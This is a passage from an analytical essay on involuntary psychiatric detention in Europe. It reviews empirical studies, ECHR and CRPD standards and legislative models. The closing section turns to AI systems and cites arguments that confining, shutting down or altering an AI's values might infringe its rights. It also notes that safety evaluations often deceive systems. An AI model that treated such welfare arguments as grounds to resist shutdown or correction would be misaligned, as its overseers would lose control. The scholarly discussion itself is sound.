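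The estimates cover only patients about whom doctors would disagree, roughly 43 per cent of the sample. Patients whom every doctor would detain, or every doctor would send home, get the same decision whoever is on duty, so they don't affect the difference between doctors' results. Detention may well save lives among patients whom every doctor would detain, but this study could not detect that. Welle told MindSite News (*In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*, 2025) that abolishing the system would be "a tragic conclusion" to draw from the work. He wants doctors to detain fewer people in borderline cases.

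Emanuel and colleagues looked for reasons why detention might do harm. Detention disrupted people's lives without connecting them to lasting treatment. Earnings fell by about 1,100 dollars in the following quarter. An employee who is absent for several days without explanation can easily lose a job. More people with no recent history of homelessness also used shelters. Detained patients were no more likely than released ones to use outpatient care afterwards or to collect their antipsychotic medication.

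deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts both that doctors saw patients at random and that a doctor affects the outcome only through the decision to detain. The first doubt has a fairly good answer. Emanuel and colleagues checked whether patients' recorded characteristics predicted how strict a doctor they would see, and found no significant relationship. Nobody can test the second assumption directly. It is plausible for detained patients, because a different team treated them on the ward, but less so for released ones, since a doctor who rarely detains may also be better at arranging help at home.

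Emanuel and colleagues excluded people who signed themselves into hospital, some of whom may have done so after a doctor decided not to detain them. If lenient doctors tend to persuade their sickest patients to sign in, the released patients left in the study will be healthier than average, and detention will look more harmful than it is.

The results may also not apply in Europe. American patients can receive large bills for care they refused, and many European employees are better protected against losing their jobs through illness. Pittsburgh's doctors detain a high proportion of the people they see, so their borderline patients may be less ill than borderline patients elsewhere. Even so, this is the strongest evidence available on detention in doubtful cases, and it suggests that detention does harm.

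### Germany's eight months without forced medication

German courts unintentionally created an experiment in banning forced medication, but not detention. *Refusing Medication Therapy in Involuntary Inpatient Treatment* describes how the Federal Constitutional Court sharply restricted compulsory treatment in 2011. In June 2012 the federal supreme court held that no existing law provided a sufficient basis for such treatment. Until a new guardianship law took effect in February 2013, doctors could still detain people but could medicate them against their will only in an immediate emergency.

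*Auswirkungen der vorübergehend fehlenden Rechtsgrundlage für Zwangsbehandlungen auf die Häufigkeit aggressiver Vorfälle* (2014) covers seven hospitals in the state of Baden-Württemberg and 2,644 stays by people with schizophrenic or manic disorders. While there was temporarily no legal basis for compulsory treatment, aggressive incidents rose by more than 40 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, and so did the use of seclusion and mechanical restraint. Among patients who had stays in both periods, the increases exceeded 100 per cent.

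A later count that included the following winter showed smaller increases but made the link to the ban more convincing. Staff in the seven hospitals used seclusion or restraint 686 times before the ban, 838 times during it and 624 times after it ended. Violent incidents rose from 297 to 346, then fell to 265. The share of patients secluded or restrained hardly changed, so the increase probably came from repeated episodes with a small group.

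The psychiatric department in Heidenheim, a small town in the same state, never went back to forced medication. Violence and mechanical restraint did not increase, and the department's use of antipsychotic drugs fell by more than 40 per cent. But it had already used less coercion than most hospitals. Before the rulings, it had used forced medication in only two to five cases a year, and it had kept its doors unlocked since 1995.

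A sudden ban on one kind of force seems to lead unprepared hospitals to use more of another, but a hospital with long practice in avoiding force seems able to prevent this. The Committee would also forbid seclusion and restraint, so its supporters can fairly say that Germany tried only part of the policy. Heidenheim does not prove that the whole policy works, however, because its patients could still be detained and may have taken their medication to get out.

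### Open and locked wards

*Open-door policy versus treatment-as-usual in urban psychiatric inpatient wards*, by Indregard, Nussle and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of unlocked wards at a hospital in Oslo. Between February 2021 and February 2022, the hospital assigned 245 patients to two wards whose doors were normally open from nine in the morning until nine at night, and 311 to three locked wards. The open wards also had peer-support workers and staff trained in working with patients by agreement.

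Staff used forced medication, seclusion or restraint in 26.5 per cent of stays on the open wards and 33.4 per cent on the locked ones. The trial was designed to show that open wards were not much worse than locked ones, and it did. The difference could have been due to chance, so the trial did not establish that open wards were better. Reported violence against staff was similar in both groups, and no patients killed themselves.

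These results are relevant to how a state detains people, but they are little evidence on whether it should detain them at all. About three-quarters of the patients in each group had entered the ward involuntarily, and staff on the open wards could still lock the door when they saw no other way to keep people safe. The trial also excluded people with a record of persistent violence and those in criminal custody. A group of 245 patients is also too small to rule out a rise in a rare event. Even with no suicides among them, the true risk could be slightly above 1 per cent.

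A much larger German study has a similar problem in its findings on suicide. Huber, Schneeberger and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide risk and absconding in psychiatric hospitals*, used records of 349,574 admissions to 21 hospitals over fifteen years, and matched 145,738 cases to compare patients with similar characteristics. They found no statistically significant increase in suicide in hospitals without locked wards, and concluded that locked doors might not be able to prevent it. But the study is weak evidence for that conclusion, because its best estimate was that the odds of suicide were a third higher in those hospitals, and the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 20 per cent to a doubling.

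Huber and colleagues also found fewer suicide attempts on open wards than on locked ones. That comparison is less reliable than the one between hospitals, because staff tend to put the patients they fear for most on locked wards, and matching patients on recorded characteristics may not account for everything the staff noticed.

Locking ward doors could prevent only some inpatient suicides. Hunt, Windfuhr and colleagues (2010), in *Suicide amongst psychiatric in-patients who abscond from the ward*, counted 1,851 inpatient suicides in England and Wales between 1997 and 2006. About a quarter of these patients had absconded, as M.K. did in *Hiller*. Around 30 per cent died on the ward, and the rest died elsewhere without having absconded.

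Unlocking a ward can also have mixed effects. Smith and McCauley (2018), in *Unlocking an acute psychiatric ward*, report that when an Irish service moved from a locked ward to a new unlocked unit, violent incidents fell by 27 per cent, but unauthorised absences doubled and the hours patients spent in seclusion roughly tripled. They contrast this with a ward studied by Beaglehole and colleagues, where seclusion fell and violence rose slightly after the doors were opened. Before-and-after figures from single wards are weak evidence, especially when the building changed at the same time.

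### Why national rates differ so much

European countries bound by the same two treaties detain people at very different rates. *Outcome of Involuntary Mental Health Assessment in a Psychiatric Department in Greece* cites a comparison in which the annual rate of compulsory admission ranged from 14.5 per 100,000 people in Italy to 282 in Austria, about nineteen times as high. Rates already varied widely around 2000, from 6 to 218 per 100,000 across the European Union, according to *The Low Proportion and Associated Factors of Involuntary Admission*.

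Serious mental illness is very unlikely to be nineteen times as common in Austria. Some of the difference may come from how countries count detentions, since one may record every short emergency hold and another only court orders. *Comparison of coercive practices in worldwide mental healthcare* found that a median of 41 per cent of psychiatric admissions were involuntary, while the World Health Organization's figure was 10 per cent. Because estimates differ this much, a country's exact position in a ranking deserves little weight.

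The wording of the law seems to explain little of the variation in compulsory admission rates. *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* reports an EU comparison in which legal procedures hardly correlated with admission rates. Rates also vary within countries. In *Area-level factors associated with variation in involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation across England*, Minchin, Christiansen and colleagues (2024) looked for explanations across 205 areas that all apply the same statute.

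Who makes the decision and what alternatives are available may matter more. In Geneva, the involuntary share of admissions fell significantly after the canton began allowing only certified psychiatrists to order involuntary admissions in 2006, according to *Factors associated with involuntary hospitalisation for psychiatric patients in Switzerland*. A partnership between police, social services and health services had a similar effect in the Netherlands. Italy has relied more on community services than many other countries, which may help explain its low rate of involuntary admission.

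Critics of detention can use these figures to argue that much of it is avoidable. That is probably right for the countries with the highest rates, but the rates do not measure how people fared. Some Austrians may be in hospital needlessly, and some Italians may be going without care they badly need. The weak link between law and practice is also poor evidence about what an absolute ban would do, because every law in the comparison allowed detention.

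### Crisis plans and other alternatives

A state will find it hard to show that a detention was a last resort if voluntary measures could have prevented it. The best-tested of these measures is the crisis plan, in which people write down, while they are well, what should happen if they become ill again.

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in France of people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. The protocol, *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia*, limited the trial to people who had had a compulsory admission in the previous year and now had the mental capacity to consent. Peer workers, who had themselves experienced mental illness, helped one group to write advance directives and choose someone to speak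 for them. Over the next twelve months, 27 per cent of that group had a compulsory admission, against 40 per cent of those who received usual care. On those figures, about eight people need help with a directive to prevent one of them from being detained.

English trials have been less encouraging. A small pilot of joint crisis plans had reduced detentions, as Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2010) noted in the protocol for the *CRIMSON* trial. In the full trial of 569 people, 18 per cent of those with a plan were later detained, compared with 20 per cent of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinical teams often did not engage with the plans as the researchers had intended. The French plans may have worked better because peer workers helped to write them, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

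The French result strongly supports offering such plans widely, but it is only weak evidence that they could replace detention. More than a quarter of the people who had a plan were still detained, and the trial could not include anyone too ill to consent at the start.

Compulsory treatment outside hospital, which a court might consider milder, has a worse record. A randomised trial in England found that community treatment orders did not reduce relapses or readmissions. Many voluntary services are too small for anyone to tell how much they could achieve. In Allegheny County, a team that visits people with severe mental illness several times a week serves about 500 people and took on only about 25 new ones in 2024. A typical compulsory stay in the county costs more than 8,000 dollars.

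### How patients judge their admission later

Some patients later approve of their compulsory admission. In a study published in 2010, Stefan Priebe and colleagues interviewed people who had been compulsorily admitted in eleven European countries. Three months after admission, 63 per cent of those who answered thought that it had been right. The proportion ranged from 46 to 86 per cent across countries.

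This is a serious difficulty for the view that detention always betrays the patient's own values. But about three in ten of the original participants did not take part in the later interviews, and they may have been angrier than the rest. People who still depend on a psychiatric service may also hesitate to criticise it. More than a third of those who did answer thought the admission had been wrong, and a judge who signs an order cannot reliably predict which patients will think so.

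Emanuel and colleagues cite research by Jordan and McNiel in which patients who felt coerced into admission were more likely to attempt suicide after discharge. This does not prove that coercion was the cause, because the sickest patients may be more likely both to feel coerced and to attempt suicide. But it is a reason not to assume that patients' resentment is harmless.

### How many people must be detained to prevent one harm

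Even an accurate assessment will mostly pick out people who would have been safe, if the harm it tries to predict is rare. A calculation shows how large the effect is. Let *p* be the share of people who would come to harm without detention, *s* the share of those people whom doctors correctly identify, *f* the share of everyone else whom they detain by mistake, and *e* the share of harms that detention prevents. The number of people detained for each harm prevented is:

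(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) ÷ (*esp*)

Two of the base rates in the table are the Pittsburgh figures for borderline patients over three months, and the third is invented. The table assumes that doctors assess 10,000 people. It also uses invented accuracy figures, with doctors identifying 70 per cent of the people who would come to harm and wrongly detaining 20 per cent of the others.

| Harm | Base rate | People detained | Of these, would have come to harm | Detained per harm prevented, if detention always works | If it works half the time |
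|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for violent crime | 3.3% | 2,165 | 231 | 9 | 19 |
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2,055 | 77 | 27 | 53 |
| A much rarer harm, such as a killing | 0.1% | 2,005 | 7 | 286 | 573 |

Even if detention always worked, the state would have to detain 27 people to prevent one death by suicide or overdose, and the other 26 would have survived at home. If prediction improved so that doctors identified 90 per cent of the people at risk and wrongly detained only 10 per cent of the others, they would still detain 11 people for each death prevented.

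These figures leave out any harm that detention causes. If detention led to the death of one in every hundred people detained by mistake, about 20 of the 1,978 such people in the second row would die. That compares with 77 lives saved if detention always works, or about 38 if it works half the time.

The number of people detained for each death prevented falls quickly as the danger becomes more obvious. If one in five of the people assessed would otherwise die, doctors who are no more accurate would detain only about two people to prevent one death. The woman who is starving because she thinks her food is poisoned is an extreme case. Her doctors have little to predict, because almost anyone who goes on refusing food will die.

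No calculation can settle how many unnecessary detentions are justified to save one life. Someone might accept 27 short stays in a decent hospital to prevent one death but refuse 286 long ones to prevent a killing.

### What the evidence means for "warranting confinement"

Bartlett complained that the second Winterwerp criterion, "warranting confinement", is so vague that doctors may treat similar patients differently. The doctors in Pittsburgh treated similar patients differently even though they worked under the same statute.

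If competent doctors would disagree about whether to detain a particular person, a court has little reason to assume that detention will do more good than harm. *Plesó* already requires "true health benefits" from involuntary hospital treatment. A judge who gave weight to both that judgment and the evidence would ask what this hospital stay will achieve for this patient, what harm it may do to their work and housing, and whether a second doctor who has not seen the first doctor's opinion would also detain them. On this approach, the 34-year-old woman who has lost weight but can explain why she refuses treatment should stay at home, with the nurse's visits she has offered to accept.

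The evidence gives much less reason to change the law for people in obvious and immediate danger. Nobody has good figures on whether detention saves their lives, partly because doctors almost never release them, so researchers have no comparison group. The case for detaining them rests on clinical experience and on the fact that a person whom staff hold back from a railway line does not die there that day.

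No study has tested a full and lasting ban on compulsory admission, because no European state has introduced one. In Pittsburgh, even the doctor least inclined to detain admitted 11 per cent of patients against their will. Predictions about ending compulsory admission, whether hopeful or alarming, therefore go beyond what researchers have observed.

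## Writing a law that meets one test or both

Parliaments have to write mental health law without knowing what effect a complete ban on compulsory admission would have. They can add safeguards to an ordinary mental health act, exclude some diagnoses from it, replace it with a law based on mental capacity or danger, or repeal it. Governments have tried each of these, at least in part.

### Regulating detention more strictly

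The least disruptive option is to keep compulsory admission but tighten its conditions. Since 2012 the Council of Europe has been trying to do this across the continent through a protocol to the Oviedo Convention, its treaty on biomedicine.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Additional Protocol concerning the protection of human rights and dignity* (2020) covers adults outside criminal proceedings. Under Article 11, a state could place or treat someone without consent only if all of these conditions were met:

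- The person's current mental health condition creates a significant risk of serious harm, either to others or to their own health. If the risk is to their own health, their ability to decide about the measure must also be severely impaired.
- The measure has a therapeutic purpose, which can include controlling symptoms or slowing a decline.
- Voluntary measures are not enough to deal with the risk.

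A court or another competent body would decide after at least one qualified doctor had examined the patient. It would have to hear the patient in person and take account of wishes the patient had expressed earlier. The patient would have a right to a lawyer, could bring a chosen "person of trust", and could appeal to a court or ask it for a review. Every order would have an expiry date. Staff could use seclusion or restraint only to prevent serious and imminent harm, and would have to record each use.

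These conditions are clearly stricter than the Winterwerp criteria in one respect. Article 11 of the draft would stop a state from detaining people who understand a treatment and refuse it, if they endanger only themselves, whereas the Court allows this. The protection does not cover patients who endanger others, however well they understand the decision.

The draft also declares that a mental disorder "in itself" shall in no case justify placement or treatment. This closely follows Article 14 of the CRPD, but the CRPD's drafters removed qualifiers like "in itself". The protocol fails Article 14 as the Committee reads it, because a mental health condition is among the grounds for detention. The drafters later replaced "persons with mental disorders" with "persons". Carmen Leyte, a doctor who reported on the draft for the Parliamentary Assembly, pointed out that this did not change the substance,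 since most of the people affected are disabled.

The project grew out of a 2004 recommendation on the same subject. When officials checked how governments were applying it, they found serious gaps in some national laws. The Assembly first opposed a protocol in 2016. The ministers replied that it would help prevent abuses and encourage a gradual move to voluntary care. The drafting committee finished its text in 2020 and decided in November 2021 to present it to the ministers. The ministers did not adopt it. In May 2022 they asked for further documents, including a recommendation on voluntary measures, and in February 2025 they sent the whole package to the Assembly.

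On 28 January 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly unanimously gave a negative opinion on the protocol. It told the ministers to commission a study of whether the protocol was compatible with the CRPD before they considered it any further. It also suggested a more flexible instrument, since the ultimate aim was to phase out involuntary measures.

The protocol's supporters have a reasonable case. The Council of Europe says that many member states already protect patients adequately but others do not, and that a binding text would give patients in those countries indisputable rights and give their legislatures a model. Its anti-torture committee supported the project. Leyte opposed this text but accepted that states cannot give up involuntary measures immediately and must regulate them in the meantime. Spivak's treatment in Ukraine shows what can happen when the law is weak. The protocol would have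 required the district court to hear him in person and allowed him to start a review himself.

However, the protocol might not protect the patients who need it most. Joining is voluntary and open only to parties to the Oviedo Convention, which Germany and the United Kingdom have never ratified. The ECHR already requires proper medical evidence, hearings and reviews, and a government that neglects those duties is unlikely to accept similar ones voluntarily.

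Opponents argue that the protocol would make coercion harder to abolish. Each state would still be legally free to give patients more protection, including by repealing its detention powers. The greater risk is the protocol's effect on the Court, which looks for a consensus among European states when it interprets the ECHR, as it did in *Caamaño Valle*. If many governments ratified the protocol, the Court would have new evidence of a consensus in favour of compulsory admission.

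On 17 June 2026 the Council of Europe's ministers adopted *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)8 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026), on autonomy in mental healthcare. Its general rule is that care needs the person's free and informed consent or, where the law regards them as unable to consent, respect for their will and preferences. Exceptions should be subject to "strict legal safeguards", but the recommendation does not list them, so a drafter cannot take conditions for detention from it. It is more useful on advance planning, complaints, early access to community care and the involvement of former patients in writing the law. It does not bind states, though the ministers are to examine within five years how states have applied it.

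According to the European Disability Forum's *Briefing to the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2026), a group reporting to the ministers was still negotiating the protocol's adoption in June and July. The Committee had welcomed the Assembly's vote in March, as UN Geneva (2026) reported, and had asked for the draft to be withdrawn. It repeated the demand in an open letter on 1 July. According to a UN official's summary at the United Nations' *843rd Meeting, 35th Session, Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2026), the letter called on the Council of Europe to halt any action that perpetuates coercion in mental health. The Committee's chair, Mee-yeon Kim, told the same meeting that she had pressed for the CRPD's approach to detention in an exchange with the Court's judges in Strasbourg in late June.

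On 6 July thirteen organisations argued in Mental Health Europe's *Joint Statement* (2026) that the new recommendation strengthened the case for dropping the protocol. In *A Vote Against Making Things Worse*, Heuwing (2026) still described the protocol as a draft on 29 September. Heuwing thought it premature to call the Assembly's vote a landmark because the underlying conflict between the two systems remained. The ministers do not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the protocol since then.

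### Taking some diagnoses out of the law

A legislature can also keep its detention power but exempt certain groups. The Mental Health Act 2025 does this in England and Wales for autistic people and people with learning disabilities. About 2,000 of them were in mental health hospitals in England when the Act became law on 30 October 2025, and some had been there for years because nobody had arranged a suitable home for them.

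The new statute amends the Mental Health Act 1983, which has two main powers of civil detention. Section 2 allows detention for up to 28 days for assessment, and section 3 allows detention for treatment. Autism used to count as a mental disorder under both. A learning disability counted under section 3 only if it came with abnormally aggressive or seriously irresponsible conduct. Under the amended law, a person with either condition can be detained under section 3 only if they also have another mental disorder that warrants detention, such as a psychotic illness. Doctors can still use section 2 for people with either condition, and criminal courts can still send them to hospital.

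The Act also raises the threshold for other patients. Doctors must find that serious harm may occur unless they detain the person, and must consider how likely the harm is and how soon it would happen. Treatment under section 3 must have a reasonable prospect of benefiting the patient, and the first period of detention falls from six months to three.

When the Act passed, the government expected to phase it in over about ten years. It said it would not end section 3 detention for autistic people and people with learning disabilities until there was enough support in the community. That is prudent if the alternative is to discharge people without support, but it gives them no date on which they can insist on leaving. The Committee's 2022 guidelines reject making the end of detention wait for community support.

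The amended law should satisfy the Court. Its higher threshold also answers part of Bartlett's complaint about vague laws, because it requires doctors to estimate how likely the harm is and when it might occur. But the law fails the Committee's test, since a woman with schizophrenia can still be detained because of a mental disorder, and an autistic man can still be held in hospital for 28 days because of his autism.

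The main danger is that people move from one kind of detention to another. In 1992 New Zealand's mental health act stopped covering people whose only condition was an intellectual disability. Courts then had no suitable order for those who committed offences, and in 2003 parliament passed a separate statute for their compulsory care. In England, a doctor who wants to keep an autistic patient on a ward may look for a second diagnosis. Anxiety and depression are common among autistic people, so a second diagnosis will often be easy to find, though the condition must still be serious enough to warrant detention.

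If the patient lacks mental capacity, a hospital or care home may be able to use the Mental Capacity Act 2005 instead. Since the UK Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, some of those arrangements may not legally count as detention. H.L., an autistic man with no detention order to challenge, was in much the same position before he won his case at the European Court of Human Rights.

### One law for physical and mental illness

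A fusion law abolishes the special rules for psychiatric patients. Doctors may treat a patient without consent, whether for schizophrenia or a broken hip, only if the patient lacks the mental capacity to decide. John Dawson and George Szmukler proposed the model in 2006, and Northern Ireland was the first jurisdiction to enact it, in the Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016.

The Act applies from the age of 16. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, appreciate its relevance and weigh it, or communicate a decision. The cause of the impairment or disturbance doesn't matter, so concussion and dementia both count. Before concluding that a person lacks capacity, staff must give them all practicable help to make the decision.

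To detain someone who lacks capacity, the authorities must also show a risk of serious harm to the person or serious physical harm to others. Detention must be proportionate to that risk and in the person's best interests, and whoever judges those interests must have special regard to the person's past and present wishes. As an exception, the Act allows a criminal court to detain an offender with a disorder to protect the public even if the offender has capacity, although doctors still may not treat an offender who has the capacity to refuse treatment and does so.

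Most of the Act was still not in force in 2025, nine years after it passed. The Department of Health had brought the parts on research and deprivation of liberty into force in late 2019. Compulsory admission to psychiatric hospitals still took place mainly under the law the Act was meant to replace, the Mental Health (Northern Ireland) Order 1986, which does not make lack of capacity a condition of detention. Northern Ireland therefore offers little evidence of how a complete fusion law would work.

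The part of Northern Ireland's fusion law that is in force led to the UK Supreme Court case that overruled *Cheshire West*. The health minister wanted to revise the code of practice so that people without capacity could consent to their living arrangements by expressing their wishes and feelings, and Northern Ireland's Attorney General asked the court whether that would be lawful. A fusion law extends formal safeguards to large numbers of care home residents as well as psychiatric patients, so a government short of money has a reason to define fewer people as detained.

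A complete fusion law should satisfy the Court if the authorities also produce the medical evidence that *Winterwerp* requires. Its weak point before the Court is the right to life, because under a pure version the hospital in *Rabone* could not legally have stopped a suicidal patient who understood what she was doing. Doctors who fear such a death may interpret incapacity so broadly that it covers almost anyone who wants to die.

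The Committee would reject the Northern Irish Act for two reasons. The first is that its definition of incapacity refers to an impairment of the mind or brain, which makes impairment a ground for detention. A drafter could avoid this by defining incapacity only as being unable to make the decision, whatever the reason, as Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 does. The second reason would still apply to such a law, because Article 12 of the CRPD forbids taking a decision away from a disabled person on the ground that they make it badly.

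In General Comment No. 1 the Committee also objects that states apply capacity tests in a discriminatory way, and doubts that anyone can accurately assess how another person's mind works. Even a fair test will mainly affect disabled people, because most people who lack capacity for a long time have dementia, a learning disability, a brain injury or a severe mental illness. That effect alone is a weak objection to a test. An eyesight test for drivers mainly affects people with poor sight, and it is defensible because drivers need to see.

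The objection is much stronger if doctors use the test mainly on psychiatric patients who refuse treatment. A statute could reduce this problem by requiring an assessment whenever any patient refuses treatment they would probably die without. It could also require hospitals to publish the results by diagnosis. These measures would not satisfy the Committee, but the published results would show whether the law was applied neutrally in practice.

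Under a complete fusion law, the 34-year-old woman in the milder version of the invented case would stay at home, because she can explain why she refuses hospital. The judge would not have to predict how fast her health will decline, which is the hardest part of her case under the Winterwerp criteria.

A woman who believes that her food is poisoned can probably repeat what a doctor tells her about starvation, but she cannot weigh it, because she thinks eating will kill her. If help from staff and friends made no difference, the authorities could take her to hospital and feed her. They would need a separate assessment before injecting an antipsychotic, because she may be able to decide about a drug she has taken before even if she cannot decide about food.

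Six weeks later she is eating and can explain why she objects to the medication. If she understands the risk of relapse, the injections must stop, and she may go home even if her psychiatrist thinks it is too early. Under the Winterwerp criteria, a judge might still keep her in hospital.

### Detaining people for danger alone

A disability-neutral law would apply the same rule to dangerous people whether or not they have a mental disorder. It would be hard to reconcile with the ECHR, because being dangerous is not one of the six grounds on which Article 5 allows detention.

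German preventive detention shows how such a law can work after a conviction. When a court sentences someone for serious violent or sexual offences, it can order that he remain in custody after his prison term, usually if he has committed earlier offences and has a propensity to commit further serious ones. The ordinary rule does not require a mental disorder. The detention has no fixed end, but courts must review it regularly. Germany was holding around 600 people in preventive detention in the early 2020s.

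The Court accepts these orders as detention after conviction, under Article 5(1)(a), if the sentencing court made them as part of its judgment. They probably meet the Committee's test too. The Guidelines leave states free to use criminal law against disabled people who harm others, although paragraph 13 is unclear about detention for future danger.

In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the detention order came years after the conviction. Daniel Ilnseher was 19 when he strangled a woman who was out jogging in 1997. In 1999 a court convicted him of murder under juvenile law, found him fully responsible and sentenced him to ten years, the maximum. German law did not then allow preventive detention for young offenders sentenced under juvenile law. The law changed to allow it in July 2008, just as his sentence was ending, and he stayed in custody. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned the first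 order for his preventive detention in 2011, and a court in Regensburg made a new one in August 2012.

After the Strasbourg ruling of 2009 against retrospective detention, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had limited such orders to offenders who had a mental disorder and were highly likely to commit the most serious violent or sexual crimes. The Regensburg court relied on expert evidence that Ilnseher was a sexual sadist.

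The Grand Chamber could not treat his detention as the result of his conviction, because the original judgment did not include the order, which came thirteen years later. He was also not about to commit a specific offence that the authorities needed to prevent, so only Article 5(1)(e) could justify the detention. The judges held by fifteen votes to two that he was a person of unsound mind and that his detention from June 2013, in a new centre offering therapy, was lawful. A majority also decided that detention to treat his disorder was no longer a penalty, so it did not breach the ban on retrospective punishment.

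Without the diagnosis, Germany would very probably have had to release Ilnseher, even if he had been just as dangerous. The closed list in Article 5 is meant to restrain governments, but here it led Germany to add a mental disorder to its conditions for detention. The Committee would condemn the result because it makes detention depend on a disorder.

A neutral power over people who have not been convicted has the same problem. Suppose a parliament lets courts detain anyone who is likely to cause serious injury, and a judge uses the power against a man who has a violent temper and a grudge but no mental disorder. His detention breaches Article 5 unless the police can point to a specific offence he is about to commit. Even if they can, they cannot hold him for long. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018) the Court accepted that police could hold football spectators for over seven hours to prevent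 a brawl, and stressed that the detention was short.

If a judge uses the statute to detain a man with psychosis, the government can defend the detention before the European Court of Human Rights with a psychiatric report. Although the statute would apply to everyone, the Court would uphold long detentions under it only for people with a mental disorder. The psychiatric report would also be the best evidence of discrimination before the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

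This limits what a neutral rescue power could do. Police who pull someone back from the edge of a bridge and hold them for a few minutes have probably not deprived them of liberty under Article 5. Taking the starving woman to hospital for a week would deprive her of liberty, and the government would need medical proof of her disorder to defend it. It could not hold a mentally well hunger striker on that basis. A rescue power that satisfies both bodies could therefore allow people to be held only very briefly, and the Committee has not said whether it would accept even that.

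The main danger of a neutral law is that the state treats people equally by detaining more of them. Killings are so rare that the state might have to detain hundreds of people to prevent one, and if the law did not require a disorder, there would be no medical limit on whom the state could detain.

### Repealing the power and offering support

Peru has gone further than most countries in reforming legal capacity, on which compulsory admission often depends. Legislative Decree 1384 of September 2018 recognised the full legal capacity of disabled adults and ended guardianship based on disability. It also removed the civil code rule that let a guardian place a person in an institution with a judge's permission. People may now choose someone to support them in making decisions. A judge may appoint a supporter only for a person who cannot express their will even after real efforts to communicate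 with them, and must follow the best interpretation of what that person would want.

A mental health law followed in 2019. It generally required informed consent for treatment and hospital stays but kept an exception for psychiatric emergencies. Even Peru's reform fails the Committee's test if doctors can use that exception to hold a patient because of a mental disorder. By 2022 the country also had more than 200 community mental health centres, up from a few dozen five years earlier.

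Practice has changed less than the civil code. Relatives, banks and courts have sometimes treated a relative appointed as a supporter as if they were a guardian, with power to sign for the disabled person. Lima's large psychiatric hospitals stayed open. There is little reliable evidence on whether the reform reduced involuntary admissions, or on what happened to people in crisis who would previously have been detained. Peru therefore shows that a legislature can abolish guardianship while building services, but not yet that a country can do without compulsory admission.

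Italy kept compulsory admission, but it has a much longer record of closing institutions. Law 180 of 1978 stopped new admissions to the old asylums and made danger irrelevant to civil detention. Italy still allows compulsory hospital treatment if a person urgently needs treatment, refuses it, and cannot get suitable care outside hospital in time. The treatment takes place in general hospital units with no more than fifteen beds. The mayor orders it on the advice of two doctors, and a judge must confirm it. Each order lasts seven days and can be renewed.

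Italy's asylums held about 78,000 people in 1978 and fewer than 8,000 twenty years later. The country's low rate of compulsory admission suggests that a country can manage with far less detention than most of its neighbours use. But community services developed unevenly, and in poorly served regions families provided much of the care. Offenders stayed in the judicial psychiatric hospitals until Italy closed those too, and Stefania Albertani then went to an ordinary prison. The short procedure for compulsory treatment also lacked a safeguard. Only in 2025 did the Italian Constitutional Court rule that judges must hear patients before confirming their treatment, almost half a century after the Strasbourg court had found that Winterwerp should have been heard.

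Full repeal satisfies the Committee if the state also provides support that people are free to refuse. It normally satisfies the Court too, except perhaps where someone's life is in immediate danger.

A statute repealing the mental health act should also name the service that answers emergency calls at night, such as when neighbours report that a man is shouting at the walls, and say how soon it must respond. Inspectors would still need access to hospitals, care homes and group homes to find people whom staff confine informally, as H.L.'s hospital did. People who cannot complain for themselves would need an advocate who can go to court on their behalf.

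In the milder version of the invented case, the woman does well under such a law if there is a nurse to send. If her town has no crisis service, repeal gives her the right to stay at home and very little else. A legislature can repeal a detention power quickly, but recruiting the nurses may take years.

When she starts to believe that her food is poisoned, nobody is allowed to take her to hospital against her will. If she is still drinking, staff may have some time to gain her trust, but she could suffer lasting damage in that time. Under a law like Peru's, doctors might treat her as a psychiatric emergency. Under full repeal, they would have to wait until she accepted help or lost consciousness.

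If she died, her family could take the state to the European Court of Human Rights. The authorities knew of an immediate risk to her life, so the outcome would depend on what the Court thought they could reasonably have done. A government that had sent someone to see her every day would have a much better defence than one that had only repealed its mental health act. Even the first government might still lose, because the Court has never decided whether a state may leave itself without any power to prevent such a death.

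The table gives the probable result for each kind of law. Passing before the Court also depends on the authorities following the Court's rules on evidence, milder measures, treatment and review.

| Approach | Conditions for detention | Example | The Court | The Committee | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | Mental health condition, serious risk, therapeutic purpose, nothing milder enough | Draft Oviedo protocol | Pass | Fail | Detention becomes harder to abolish |
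| Narrow the categories | Mental disorder and serious harm, with some diagnoses excluded | Mental Health Act 2025 | Pass | Fail | People move to other forms of detention |
| Fusion law | Lack of mental capacity and a risk of serious harm | Northern Ireland's 2016 Act, partly in force | Pass, but a capable suicidal patient may raise Article 2 | Fail | Doctors stretch the idea of incapacity |
| Disability-neutral law, after conviction | Serious offences and likely reoffending | German preventive detention ordered at sentencing | Pass | Probably pass, but unsettled | Long detention based on poor predictions |
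| Disability-neutral law, without conviction | Likely serious injury, whatever the cause | Invented statute | Fail, unless an offence is imminent or the person has a serious disorder | Unsettled | The state detains more people |
| Repeal and support | None based on impairment | Peru in part; no complete European example | Pass, except perhaps where life is in immediate danger | Pass | People in crisis get neither detention nor help |

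## Applying the two tests to restrictions on AI systems

Both treaties protect human beings. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that AI systems may one day hold rights too, and that confining a system, shutting it down or forcibly changing its values would infringe those rights. Some of these writers use the law on compulsory admission to explain how a state could limit them.

### What writers on AI rights propose

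In 2025 Long, Sebo and Sims asked whether AI safety and AI welfare are in tension. Developers test and restrict AI systems to protect people, and some of what they do would be troubling if the systems had interests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) notes, for instance, that many safety evaluations rely on deceiving the system about its situation. It argues that safety researchers should study welfare anyway, because states that function like welfare would affect a system's behaviour whatever its moral status. This is a good reason to measure welfare, but developers would still need a way to decide when to override it.

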